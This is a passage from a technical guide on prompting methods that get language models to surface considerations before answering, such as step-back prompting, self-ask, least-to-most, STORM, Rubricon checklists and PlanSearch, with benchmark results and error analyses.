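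The repaired answers that Zheng and colleagues published also give reason for doubt. In all three physics examples, the original wrong answer already stated or used the relevant formula. The direct answer to the gas problem quoted PV = nRT and then concluded that the pressure falls by a factor of 16. In a problem about the speed of water in a pipe, the model set up 18 × (2/3)² correctly but calculated 12 instead of 8. The model had already recalled the principle, so step-back prompting seems to have helped by making it work more methodically.

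In a chemistry example, the improvement seems more like better recall. The question asked for the numbers of protons, neutrons and electrons in potassium-40 in potassium sulfate. When asked directly, the model answered 19 electrons, overlooking the one potassium loses in the compound. After step-back prompting, it gave the correct number, 18, and mentioned the lost electron. However, the only principle it had listed was the definition of atomic number, which concerns protons. This fits factual priming, but a single selected example can't rule out chance.

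### Related methods

Three other methods also have the model write something relevant before it answers. The fridge question from earlier shows how they differ.

| Method | What the model might write first | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Step-back prompting | The general rule about what happens to fridges that lie on their side | The model misapplies a correct rule |
| Generated knowledge | Separate facts, such as "A fridge compressor contains oil" | A statement is irrelevant or misleading |
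| Recitation | A passage about transport, as a fridge manual might put it | The passage contains a false detail |
| Analogical prompting | A similar problem with its solution, such as moving a freezer | The solution is wrong or doesn't carry over |

In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write up to 20 short statements about each question. They showed it examples that supplied useful facts without giving away the answer. For "penguins have ___ wings", the example statement was that birds have two wings and a penguin is a bird.

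A second model then answered the question once without any statement and once with each statement. The method chooses the answer that received the highest probability in any of these runs:

chosen answer = the *a* that maximises max p(a | kₘ, q), for m = 0, 1, …, M.

Here *q* is the question, kₘ is one of the *M* statements, and *m* = 0 means no statement. A useful fact can determine the answer even if the other 19 statements are irrelevant, but so can a false statement that makes the model very confident in a wrong answer.

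On QASC, a set of primary-school science questions, giving Google's T5 model statements generated by GPT-3 raised its accuracy from 44.9% to 55.0%. Controls on a separate development set suggest that much of the benefit came from having any text on the topic. T5 scored 48.2% alone, 49.4% with random sentences, 55.8% with GPT-3's continuations of the question and 58.3% with the generated statements. Accuracy stopped improving at about 20 statements and then declined. Since GPT-3 wrote the statements, some of the gain may also have come from knowledge that T5 lacked.

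The method can bring out an overlooked constraint. A survey of prompting methods, *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023), gives the example of asking a model whether a tank or a car is more likely to fit through an infinitely wide entrance. The model's direct answers mostly left out the height of the entrance, but its answer included the height after it first generated relevant knowledge.

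In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) have the model write out a passage from memory and then answer from it. They compare this to a student who can't name the tenth decimal of π directly but can recite 3.1415926535 and read off the last digit. Textbooks contain the sequence but seldom state which digit comes tenth. Calderon and colleagues later found that models can often complete a fact in its original passage but not recall it in reply to a question, which makes this explanation more plausible.

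On HotpotQA, whose questions require two or more facts, PaLM-62B gave the exact answer to 20.5% of questions when answering directly, 23.7% with chain of thought and 26.5% with recitation. The fairest comparison is between chain of thought and recitation, because both used a majority vote over 20 attempts, while the direct answer came from a single attempt.

A false recitation usually leads to a wrong answer. Sampling several passages can help guard against this, but more random sampling produces more false passages as well as more varied ones. Sun and colleagues therefore had the model sample varied section headings, then write the most probable passage under each. This required extra training, because models don't readily connect a question with a heading.

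**Analogical prompting.** In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) told the model to recall three to five related problems, solve them and then solve the one it was given. On the competition problems in MATH, GPT-3.5 scored 37.3% with this method, against 33.9% with plain chain of thought and 34.9% with fixed examples written by people. The method needs a model that knows the subject. On GSM8K, an older, weaker model did better with examples from a database (11%) than with examples it wrote itself (9%), while a stronger model did better with its own (61% against 57%).

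An experiment with programming problems supports stating the principle first. GPT-3.5 solved 9% of the problems on the first attempt with plain chain of thought, and 13% when it generated its own examples first. When it also wrote a short tutorial on the core concepts, it solved 15%. The tutorial worked better before the examples than after them, because it led the model to choose example problems that used the same method. On a problem about products of numbers in a sequence, the model without the tutorial tended to recall superficially similar problems about palindromes.

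Yasunaga and colleagues also read 50 right and 50 wrong solutions to maths problems. Of the wrong ones, 10 came after irrelevant examples and 12 came after relevant examples with wrong solutions. In the other 28, the examples were sound but the model still failed, often because the new problem was harder or because it copied an example too closely. Of the right solutions, 15 came after irrelevant or wrongly solved examples, so the model can evidently succeed despite a bad example.

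### Newer tests

Researchers have since tested variants of step-back prompting on newer models, with mixed results. For *PhySense*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote 380 physics problems that an expert can solve quickly with one principle, such as symmetry. They compared a plain prompt with one that named a relevant principle. This test is easier than step-back prompting in one respect, because the model doesn't have to find the principle itself.

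The hint barely helped the reasoning models. DeepSeek R1 improved from 8.9% to 11.6% (10 more problems), Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking from 28.4% to 29.5% (4 more), and o4-mini-high from 35.3% to 35.8% (2 more). Xu and colleagues suggest that the models can already identify when to use the principles but misapply them, which agrees with the 2023 error analysis.

Some of the hints may have been too general. For a problem about a chain of quantum particles, o4-mini-high received a hint to consider the system's symmetries. The model used two of the three relevant symmetries but missed the third, time reversal, as it had without the hint. A step-back question can fail in the same way if its answer names a broad principle but not the specific form the problem needs.

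More favourable evidence comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Schema for In-Context Learning*. They use the term "schema dormancy" for when a model can reason in a certain way if prompted to, but doesn't do so unprompted. In their method, the model outlines an approach to the problem, refines it using a similar solved example, and then answers. They tested five outline templates, including one based on step-back prompting, with Gemini 2.0 Flash and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

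All five templates improved on a chain-of-thought prompt with the same example. This supports writing an outline first, but it doesn't show that a general principle works better than any other kind of outline. In the main experiments, which used a chain-of-thought template with seven models, the average gain was 5.1 points. The gain was largest when the solved example was almost identical to the question, and the method did worse when a biology example accompanied physics and chemistry questions.

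Step-back prompting is also still used to write search queries. *RAGSmith* (2025) and *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) both include it among the interchangeable parts of a retrieval system, alongside methods that reword a question or split it up. The TimeQA results support this use well, and it doesn't depend on the model's memory. For answers from memory, a current comparison should include a prompt that simply lets the model reason, as *ReasonLab* (2026) does in its tests of several prompting techniques.

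### When to choose this form

Step-back prompting is most promising when the question is specific, the rule behind it is general, and the model states that rule reliably. The fridge question meets the first two conditions because it is about one car and one van, but the advice depends on how fridges work. A tester can check the third by asking the model for the rule behind each question in a sample and comparing its replies with a reference.

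The tester should also read the plain answers that were wrong. If most of them already contain the rule, a prompt that makes the model check its working may help more.

Some questions have no useful rule behind them. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "Who was president of the United States in 2000?", which a model can answer directly. A question about the speed of light doesn't suit the method either, because it already asks for a basic fact of physics.

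The method can also produce the wrong general question. A natural step-back question for the car-wash problem is "What should people consider when deciding whether to walk or drive?" The answer would probably mention distance, weather, fuel and exercise, all of which favour walking 50 metres on a dry day. Asking the model what must be true for the errand to succeed is a better choice here.

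## Asking sub-questions first

Step-back prompting uses one question broader than the user's. Other methods use several narrower questions and build the answer from the replies. These methods suit questions that depend on a chain of facts, where the model needs one fact to look up the next.

### How self-ask works

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced self-ask in 2022. Take the question "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" Researchers call this a two-hop question, because it takes two facts to answer. A prompt in the style of self-ask could read:

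> Question: "In what year was the director of Jaws born?"
>
> Before you answer, write the first smaller question you need to settle, and answer it. Repeat this until you need no more questions. Then give the final answer.

The model then works through four steps:

1. It writes a follow-up question: who directed Jaws?
2. It writes an intermediate answer: Steven Spielberg.
3. It puts that name into the next follow-up question: when was Steven Spielberg born?
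4. It answers 1946, has nothing left to ask, and gives 1946 as the final answer.

A search engine, rather than the model, can answer the follow-up questions. A program pauses the model after each question, runs the search, inserts the result and lets the model continue. The second search is then a simple one about Spielberg, which the model could write only after receiving the first answer.

According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), self-ask beat plain chain of thought by a few percentage points on three sets of multi-hop questions. Most of its advantage over answering directly may therefore come from writing out any reasoning at all.

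Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026), in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, gave two Llama models about 10,000 tokens of retrieved text per question. A prompt that asked for sub-questions raised the smaller model's accuracy from 67.0% to 75.6% on HotpotQA and from 31.4% to 52.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of multi-hop questions. The larger model gained less, going from 78.0% to 79.8% on HotpotQA and from 48.8% to 56.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The study compared this prompt with answering directly, so it also can't separate the effect of sub-questions from that of reasoning in general.

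### The compositionality gap

Self-ask was a response to a failure in which a model can answer both parts of a question but can't combine the answers. The compositionality gap measures how common this is. It is the share of questions that a model gets wrong as a whole, out of those for which it answers both parts correctly.

Suppose a tester has 200 two-hop questions. The model answers both parts correctly for 120 of them, but answers the whole question correctly for only 78 of those 120. The gap is 42/120, or 35%. If self-ask raises the 78 to 99, it halves the gap.

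A larger model might answer both sub-questions correctly for 160 questions and get the full question right for 104 of those. It answers 26 more full questions correctly, but its gap is 56/160, still 35%. So accuracy can rise while the gap stays constant. Press and colleagues found something like this in the GPT-3 models, where larger models improved faster on single facts than on combinations, so the gap didn't shrink.

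The compositionality gap resembles the recall gap but leaves out every question with a part the model doesn't know. It also depends only on the final answer, so a model that associates a famous film with its director's birth year can pass without identifying the director.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) repeated the measurement on newer models with 18 tasks. Some tasks chain facts, such as finding the birth year of a book's author. Others involve words or numbers, such as finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Each prompt showed ten input-output examples, then a new input. On Llama 3 3B, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks.

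They then compared more models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each:

| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B and 405B | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 1B and 32B | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini (reasoning) | 49% | 18% |

Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. Llama 3 did not improve between 70 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned version with 405 billion. The reasoning models, which had a budget of 2,000 reasoning tokens, did better than their counterparts but still failed on some combinations.

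These figures may overstate the problem for ordinary questions. The main prompts never stated the task, so a model had to work out from ten pairs of titles and years that it should give the author's birth year. This rule is harder to infer than the one linking a book to its author, and a model that guessed the wrong rule would count as failing to combine the facts.

### Chains of facts without written steps

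In more recent tests, researchers ask the question in words and don't allow written reasoning. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. They tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning off, using only chains in which the model had learned every fact.

The models answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions correctly from memory. Since they knew all the facts, their compositionality gaps were 36% to 63%. When a question required four or more facts, they were right at most 12% of the time. But when the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and mixed in with 16 irrelevant chains, every model answered all the two-hop questions correctly.

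This is good evidence for writing intermediate answers down, because doing so puts the facts into the prompt, where models combine them far better. It doesn't solve the problem for long chains. With six facts stated under invented names, accuracy was between 4% and 29%. Given a list of the links in a network of 50 to 60 points, the models could almost always name a direct neighbour of a given point, but they named a point exactly two links away in only 9% to 40% of cases. For such questions, the model should write out each step as well as the facts.

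Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) shows how quickly models have improved at answering multi-step questions without writing out the steps. One two-hop question is which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so radon). GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. On three-hop questions, the figures were 3.9%, 7% and 34%, and on four-hop questions every model was at or near chance.

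The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without this filler, they scored 17% and 46% on two-hop questions. The effect resembles that of repeating "Let me think." in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues. Gemini's figure is less certain than the others because users can't switch its reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of its answers and rejected any that came back with reasoning, but some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected.

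Models combine two facts more easily when neither depends on the other. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 always gave the correct sum of uranium's atomic number and the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. Both did worse when asked for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which is lead (76 + 6 = 82). Opus 4.5 failed all 128 attempts, and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 80% of the time with filler and 20% without. Sub-questions should therefore help most when the model needs one answer before it can look up the next.

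Smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. The question gave three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. None of the models reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, although some reached about 50% when the prompt contained no other text. Asking first who was born in the same year would split the problem into two simple questions.

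### Why a written answer helps

A model can store two facts and still be unable to use one of them as the second step of an inference. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained existing models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they had learned naturally.

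Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest a reason in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). They trained a small model from scratch on invented facts and on two-hop questions that used only some of those facts. The model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in two-hop training questions, but it failed, even after long training, if it had seen that fact only on its own.

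This happens because the network looks up the two facts in different layers. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers pass it on. For a two-hop question, the lower layers find the linking item (Spielberg, in the Jaws example), and the upper layers must look up the second fact. The upper layers never learned to do this for facts that the model had seen only on their own. When the researchers changed the design so that the output passed through the same layers a second time, the model could answer every type of two-hop question.

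Writing "Steven Spielberg" as an intermediate answer probably has a similar effect. The name goes back into the lowest layer as text, leaving an ordinary question about one fact. The main experiments used a model with eight layers, so large commercial models may work differently.

### Who decides the order

Self-ask lets the model choose each sub-question after seeing the previous answer. Two related methods settle more of the work in advance.

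In least-to-most prompting, the model first breaks the problem into a list of simpler sub-questions. A program then asks them in order, adding each answer to the next prompt, and asks the original question last. In an example from *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022), Henry Killigrew married Catherine Cooke in 1566, she died in 1583, and he remarried in 1590. The question is how many years after her marriage Catherine died. With plain chain of thought, the model used the date of Henry's second wedding and answered 1590 − 1583 = 7. With least-to-most prompting, it first asked when Catherine married and when she died, and correctly answered 17.

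In plan-and-solve prompting, the user tells the model in a single prompt to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out step by step. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a replacement for "Let's think step by step". It needs no worked examples.

| Method | Who sets the order, and when | If a sub-question is wrong or missing | If an answer is wrong |
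|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ask | The model, one question at a time | The model can still ask a better one next | It can send the next question in the wrong direction |
| Least-to-most | The model writes the whole list first, and a program follows it | The gap remains unless someone checks the list | Every later prompt contains the error |
| Plan-and-solve | The model writes a plan and follows it in the same output | The model may depart from the plan, but nobody can correct it midway | The error stays in the text that the model continues from |

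Zhou and colleagues found the largest gains on tasks that are easy to split up. The table gives the accuracy of code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. In SCAN, the model has to give the actions that match a command such as "look thrice after jump", and in DROP it has to answer questions about numbers in a passage.

| Task | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of 12 words | 31.8% | 74.0% |
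| SCAN, with long commands | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| DROP, football passages | 59.6% | 73.4% |
| DROP, other passages | 74.8% | 82.5% |
| GSM8K | 60.9% | 62.4% |

The small overall gain on GSM8K came mostly from long problems. Accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.2% on problems with at least five steps, but fell from 76.7% to 74.5% on those with two. Zhou and colleagues report that when a person wrote the sub-questions, the model could solve almost all the problems it had failed. The difficulty was in finding the right sub-questions, a step that a considerations-first pipeline also leaves to the model.

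On DROP, wrong answers to sub-questions were the bigger problem. Of 20 failures, 13 came from a wrong sub-answer, 4 came from a bad list of sub-questions, and 3 were correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. One of the bad lists just reworded the original question. In one of the 13, a passage gave 2.18% as the share of a town's residents who belonged to two or more races. The model added the figure for another group and got 5.82%. It then correctly subtracted 5.82% from 100% to find the share of everyone else, but its answer was wrong because the 5.82% was wrong.

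*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) found that splitting a question into sub-questions doesn't supply facts the model lacks, although it helps the model indicate when it lacks an answer. People had verified the sub-questions in the main experiments, so bad sub-questions can't explain the result.

A model left to decide when to stop may continue for too long. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), a common error among several models on the longest questions was to continue past the necessary steps into irrelevant facts. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reasoned fully correctly on 53% of two-hop, 16% of three-hop and 9% of four-hop questions.

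The results for plan-and-solve show which omissions a plan can repair. Across six sets of maths problems, it raised GPT-3's average accuracy from 70.4% with "Let's think step by step" to 72.9%. A longer version also told the model to extract the relevant quantities, calculate intermediate results and take care with arithmetic, and it reached 76.7%. Wang and colleagues sorted the errors on 100 GSM8K problems by cause:

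| Prompt | Calculation error | Missing step | Misunderstood problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 7 | 12 | 27 |
| Plan-and-solve | 7 | 10 | 26 |
| Longer version | 5 | 7 | 27 |

The numbers are small, but the plan seems to have recovered some missing steps without correcting misunderstandings. A model that treats the car-wash question as a choice about distance has this kind of misunderstanding, and it can still write an orderly plan for walking there.

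Prompting GPT-3 to extract the quantities and then solve the problem, without asking for a plan, lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 56.4% to 50.5%. Asking for both the plan and the quantities raised it to 59.3%. Listing relevant facts may not help unless the model also works out what to do with them. All these results come from old models, and in the newer comparison in *ReasonLab*, five prompting techniques of very different complexity gave almost the same gain.

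### Questions before a long article

For a long answer, the sub-questions can determine what the text covers. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes STORM, a system that does this. It researches a topic and writes an outline before it writes the article.

STORM first finds Wikipedia articles on related topics and gives their tables of contents to the model, which uses them to propose up to five perspectives. A sixth perspective covers the basics. For the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, an event planner might ask about transport and the budget, while most people would ask for basic facts.

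For each perspective, the model plays a writer who interviews an expert for up to five rounds. The expert is also a model and answers from web searches. The writer sees the earlier answers before asking the next question, as in self-ask. Finally, the model drafts an outline from memory and revises it using the interviews.

The researchers compared the outlines with the headings of 100 human-written Wikipedia articles, chosen to be too recent for the models' training data. This measures coverage at the elicit step, before writing quality can affect it. In the table below, "Headings" is the share of the human headings that the outline covered, with partial credit for similar meanings. "Names" is the share of the named people, places and things in those headings that the outline included. GPT-3.5 asked the questions in every case, and GPT-4 wrote the outlines for the last two columns.

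| Method | Headings, GPT-3.5 | Names, GPT-3.5 | Headings, GPT-4 | Names, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline from memory | 80.2% | 32.4% | 87.7% | 34.8% |
| Outline after a search on the topic | 73.6% | 33.9% | 89.6% | 42.4% |
| STORM | 86.3% | 40.5% | 92.7% | 45.9% |
| STORM without perspectives | 84.5% | 40.1% | 92.4% | 42.7% |
| STORM with all questions written at once | 78.0% | 32.0% | 88.8% | 39.3% |

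The last row is the most useful for designing a pipeline. When the model wrote all its questions at once, without seeing any answers, most of the benefit disappeared. With GPT-3.5, the outline was slightly worse than one written from memory. The total number of questions was the same, so the gain came from follow-up questions based on what the model had read, while the perspectives added much less.

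STORM is weaker evidence that questions help a model draw on what it already knows, because the answers came from the web. The full system collected about 100 different sources per article, compared with 54 without perspectives and 40 with all the questions written at once. The recall score also doesn't fall when headings are irrelevant, or rise when they add a good point that the Wikipedia article lacks.

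The outline also mattered. Given the same material, GPT-4 included 14.1% of the named entities in the human-written article when it used an outline and 7.4% when it wrote directly from the interviews.

Ten experienced Wikipedia editors compared 20 of STORM's articles with articles from a simpler system that also searched the web and used an outline. They rated 70% of STORM's articles as well organised, against 45% for the other system. For coverage, the figures were 67.5% and 57.5%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.084). When editors preferred the simpler system, they often gave STORM a lower score for verifiability because it had invented connections between unrelated facts, which a model has more opportunities to do when it has more material.

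STORM has become a standard baseline for systems that write research reports. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) ran it with three perspectives and three rounds of questions, fewer than in the original experiments, but let it collect up to 30 references per section.

### Points beside the path

Sub-questions work well for recovering the intermediate facts that lead to an answer. The phrase "the director of Jaws" shows that the model needs a name, and the rest of the question shows that it must then find a year. Nothing in the fridge question points to the compressor. A model could ask whether the fridge fits in the car, what the petrol costs and how much the owner would save, answer all three correctly, and still recommend the car without mentioning that the fridge must stand upright afterwards.

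The same applies to an objection, such as a reason not to move the fridge at all. The answer seems complete without the objection, so nothing prompts the model to ask about it. Most of the tests above can't detect this weakness, because each of their questions has a single answer and only the facts that lead to it matter.

StrategyQA comes closer, because its questions don't spell out the steps. To answer "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", the model has to come up with the questions of when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. The longer version of plan-and-solve raised GPT-3's accuracy on this set only from 63.8% to 65.4%, compared with a rise from 65.2% to 71.9% on another set of common-sense questions. Zhou and colleagues also found that examples of how to split up maths problems don't teach a model to split up questions like the one about Aristotle. The missing facts in these questions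 still decide the answer, and it is even harder to get a model to identify a risk that leaves the main answer unchanged.

STORM's perspectives offer a partial remedy, since they bring in questions that the topic alone might not suggest. A fridge repairer and someone comparing prices would ask different questions about the move. But the perspectives improved STORM's outlines only slightly, and they came from existing articles on similar topics. For a practical question with no such articles to draw on, asking explicitly for the risks and preconditions is simpler.

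## Asking for a list of factors, preconditions or checks

With a list prompt, the user asks the model directly for the relevant points, including those that aren't steps in the reasoning from the question to its answer. The wording of the request determines which kinds of points the model lists.

### Four kinds of list

Each of the prompts below would follow the question about moving the fridge. An open list is the simplest:

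> Do not answer yet. List the points that bear on the right answer, one per line.

Asking for an open list suits questions where nobody can predict what a plain answer will leave out, but the user's wording still steers the model. The fridge question includes £70 and the size of a car, so the model may list six points that are all about money and space.

Fixed categories direct the model to places that the question doesn't mention:

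> Do not answer yet. Write the points that bear on the right answer under these headings: what the person wants to achieve; what could go wrong; what has to happen beforehand and afterwards; who else is affected; what you would need to ask. Leave a heading empty if nothing belongs under it.

Fixed headings work best when many questions share a structure and the answers keep missing the same kind of point. In the cancer study, for example, a heading such as "checks before treatment" might have led the model to include the missing hepatitis B screening and dental checks. Allowing the model to leave a heading empty discourages padding. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar instruction when it has a model sort a user's explicit requirements into five fixed types.

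Precondition listing starts from the goal:

> Do not answer yet. State the person's goal in one sentence. For each option, list what must be true for it to achieve that goal. Mark each condition as stated, likely or unknown.

This is the most direct way to find a hidden constraint like the one in the car-wash question. Asking for the conditions attached to each option makes it harder for the model to list general truths. *ARIADNE* (2026), a system for competitive programming, prompts the model to propose two to four strategies and give the risks of each and the conditions under which it applies. However, a model can state a precondition and still give it too little weight, and always prompting for obstacles may produce some that don't apply.

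The last option is a checklist written for the particular question:

> Do not answer yet. Write the checklist an expert would use to judge an answer to this question. Each item must be a yes/no check of one thing and must make sense without the question or the other items.

The requirements in this prompt come from *Rubricon*, a pipeline that writes rubrics (lists of pass/fail criteria for grading answers). Its grader receives one criterion and the answer but not the question, so each criterion has to make sense on its own. For example, "The answer handles the fridge properly" is too vague, but "The answer says that a fridge carried on its side must stand upright for some hours before anyone switches it on" is specific enough to check.

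A model can use a checklist to guide its draft and then to check it. But a specific item already contains the advice, so a mistake in the item can carry over into the answer. Models also tend to write shallow items that nearly every answer passes.

### One call or several, and which model

If the list and the answer come from separate calls, a program can trim the list before the model answers, and the answer may also improve. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) had a model describe a solution to a programming problem in words, then gave the description to a fresh instance, which wrote the code. This method, IdeaSearch, did somewhat better than chain of thought, where the model writes the reasoning and the code in one response. The researchers suspect that separating the two steps explains the difference.

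The second call can use the same model. In *Rubricon*, GPT-5.1 writes the criteria and also reviews sample answers for omissions. The reviewing call receives only the question and the answer, so the earlier work can't influence the review. A different model is worth trying when one model's lists keep missing the same points, because it may have different knowledge or preferences. It will also add its own errors, which need to be filtered out.

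### How to widen a list

The easiest way to widen a list is to sample several and merge them. Suppose a model includes a certain point in a share *p* of its lists. The chance that at least one of *n* independent lists contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With five lists, a point with *p* = 0.2 has a 67% chance of appearing, and one with *p* = 0.02 has a 10% chance. A point that the model never writes stays missing however many lists it makes. Irrelevant points also accumulate, and the merging step can't simply keep the points that appear most often, because the rare ones are the reason for sampling again. A merging prompt could read:

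> Merge these five lists of points about the same question. Treat two points as the same if they would affect the answer in the same way, even if the wording differs. Keep a relevant point even if only one list contains it.

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) gives a similar rule for solutions to maths problems. Two approaches count as the same if they share a core mechanism and differ only in style, and the model has to write one line on how each approach differs from the others.

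Different viewpoints can change what the model lists, which repeating the same prompt may not:

> Do not answer yet. List what each of these people would warn about or ask: someone who repairs fridges, the person who will lift it, and the person paying for the move. Leave out repeats.

The people should differ in what they know, not just in their opinions. A repairer would think of the compressor, while an optimist and a pessimist might both discuss the price. The gain may be small, as with STORM's perspectives.

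Another method is to write a draft and ask what it leaves out:

> Someone asked: [question]
>
> Here is an answer: [draft]
>
> Name any specific fact, condition or risk that this answer leaves out but a careful expert would have included. If the answer is adequate, return nothing.

*Rubricon* uses this method in two ways. In negative probing, the model writes the weakest plausible answer that still passes every item on the current list. A reviewer who hasn't seen the list names the defects, and another call turns the valid ones into new items. If the fridge list required only comparing costs and checking that the fridge fits, "Take the car, because the fridge fits and you save £70" would pass. The reviewer might point out that the answer doesn't mention the compressor. Completeness probing works the same way, except that the model tries to write an ideal answer.

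To test the list after each stage, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked the answers of eight models by the generated criteria and by criteria that experts had written, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives averages over four benchmarks covering professional, consumer and medical questions.

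| Stage | Average number of items | Agreement with experts' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One draft (average of five) | 20.6 | 0.359 |
| Best of the five drafts | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Adding items from the other four drafts | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Adding explicit requirements from the question | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Negative probing | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Completeness probing | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Removing bad items | 26.7 | 0.408 |

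Merging the drafts added about three items but did not improve agreement, whereas criticising a written answer did. A weak answer probably gives the reviewer something concrete to object to, while five drafts from the same prompt tend to be similar. The stages always ran in this order, so the later ones may have benefited from the earlier ones. The correlation measures how well a list ranks finished answers, and a list that does this well may not be the best guide for writing one.

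### PlanSearch

PlanSearch, which Wang and colleagues introduced in the same 2024 paper as IdeaSearch, lists observations about a programming problem before writing any code. It shows what a wide list can achieve when the results can be tested reliably.

Suppose the problem is to find the longest run of numbers in a sequence that adds up to zero. A model might observe that such a run lies between two equal running totals, and that a lookup table finds equal values quickly. Neither observation solves the problem alone, but together they nearly do. PlanSearch makes such combinations systematically:

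1. The model writes observations about the problem, usually three to six.
2. A program forms every combination of up to two observations, including the empty one.
3. For each combination, the model derives new observations, and the program combines those in the same way.
4. For each resulting set, the model describes a solution in words. It then assumes that this solution is wrong, criticises it and proposes another.
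5. The model turns each description into pseudocode and then into a Python program.

With *n* observations, the second step gives 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 combinations, so four observations give 11. If each of these leads to four new observations, there are 11 × 11 = 121 sets and, with two solutions per set, 242 programs. In practice, there were usually 300 to 400 programs. The method doesn't assume the observations are true, because their purpose is to make the model try different ideas.

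The researchers tested PlanSearch on LiveCodeBench competition problems from May to September 2024. The table shows the share of problems for which at least one program passed all the tests.

| Model | 1 program | 200, plain sampling | 200, IdeaSearch | 200, PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
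| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.3% |

With PlanSearch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.0%, 21.4 points higher than with plain sampling. The paper's abstract compares this result with 60.6%, which is GPT-4o's score. PlanSearch uses more computation per program, but when the researchers gave each method the same amount of computation, PlanSearch still scored higher if the budget was large enough.

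Two smaller experiments with GPT-4o-mini suggest why the ideas matter so much. In the first, the model's accuracy clearly rose when it received a description of a correct solution, even one of about ten tokens. In the second, the researchers took 75 problems that the model solved only some of the time, had it write five solution ideas for each, and sampled 25 programs per idea. For most ideas, nearly all the programs passed or nearly all failed, so further attempts at coding the same idea made little difference.

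The results are less encouraging for a pipeline that gives one answer. PlanSearch often lowered the success rate of a single program, most notably for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because a more varied set of ideas makes each particular idea less likely. The method needs a way to pick out the good results. Programming problems come with a few public tests, and when the researchers discarded programs that failed them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 77.1% of the problems with 20 submissions. Advice about a fridge has no such tests, so a wide list of considerations depends much more on the select step.

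PlanSearch added almost nothing to o1-mini, which already scored 90.8% and had little room to improve. But the approach is still in use. The 2026 survey *Code as Agent Harness* describes a family of planning methods that branch over observations and strategies before writing code.

*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) describes a close successor. The model writes a decision tree whose main branches are fundamentally different strategies. It then picks the four paths that best combine variety with a good chance of success, and describes each in prose without mentioning the others. One tree replaces the hundreds of combinations, and selection becomes part of the prompt.

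Current models still miss some of the variety in human solutions. *DivAlgo* (2026) measured how many of two representative human strategies appeared among ten generated programs. Ordinary sampling produced some of the alternatives, so the models didn't lack them entirely. But where the two strategies differed only in data structure, coverage was 23.3% for generated programs and 79.6% for human-written ones.

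### Keeping irrelevant points out

A request for anything missing has no natural limit, and a model that has to find omissions can invent a need for another caveat. *Rubricon* addresses this with a rule that its reviewer may raise a missing item only if it bears on the situation the user described, the question they asked or an action they proposed.

The rule excludes caveats about actions the user didn't propose and circumstances the user gave no sign of. It also excludes technical detail beyond the level of the question and optional good practice that wouldn't change the answer. When an item is doubtful, the reviewer leaves it out if the answer would still be correct without it and it only concerns something the user didn't raise.

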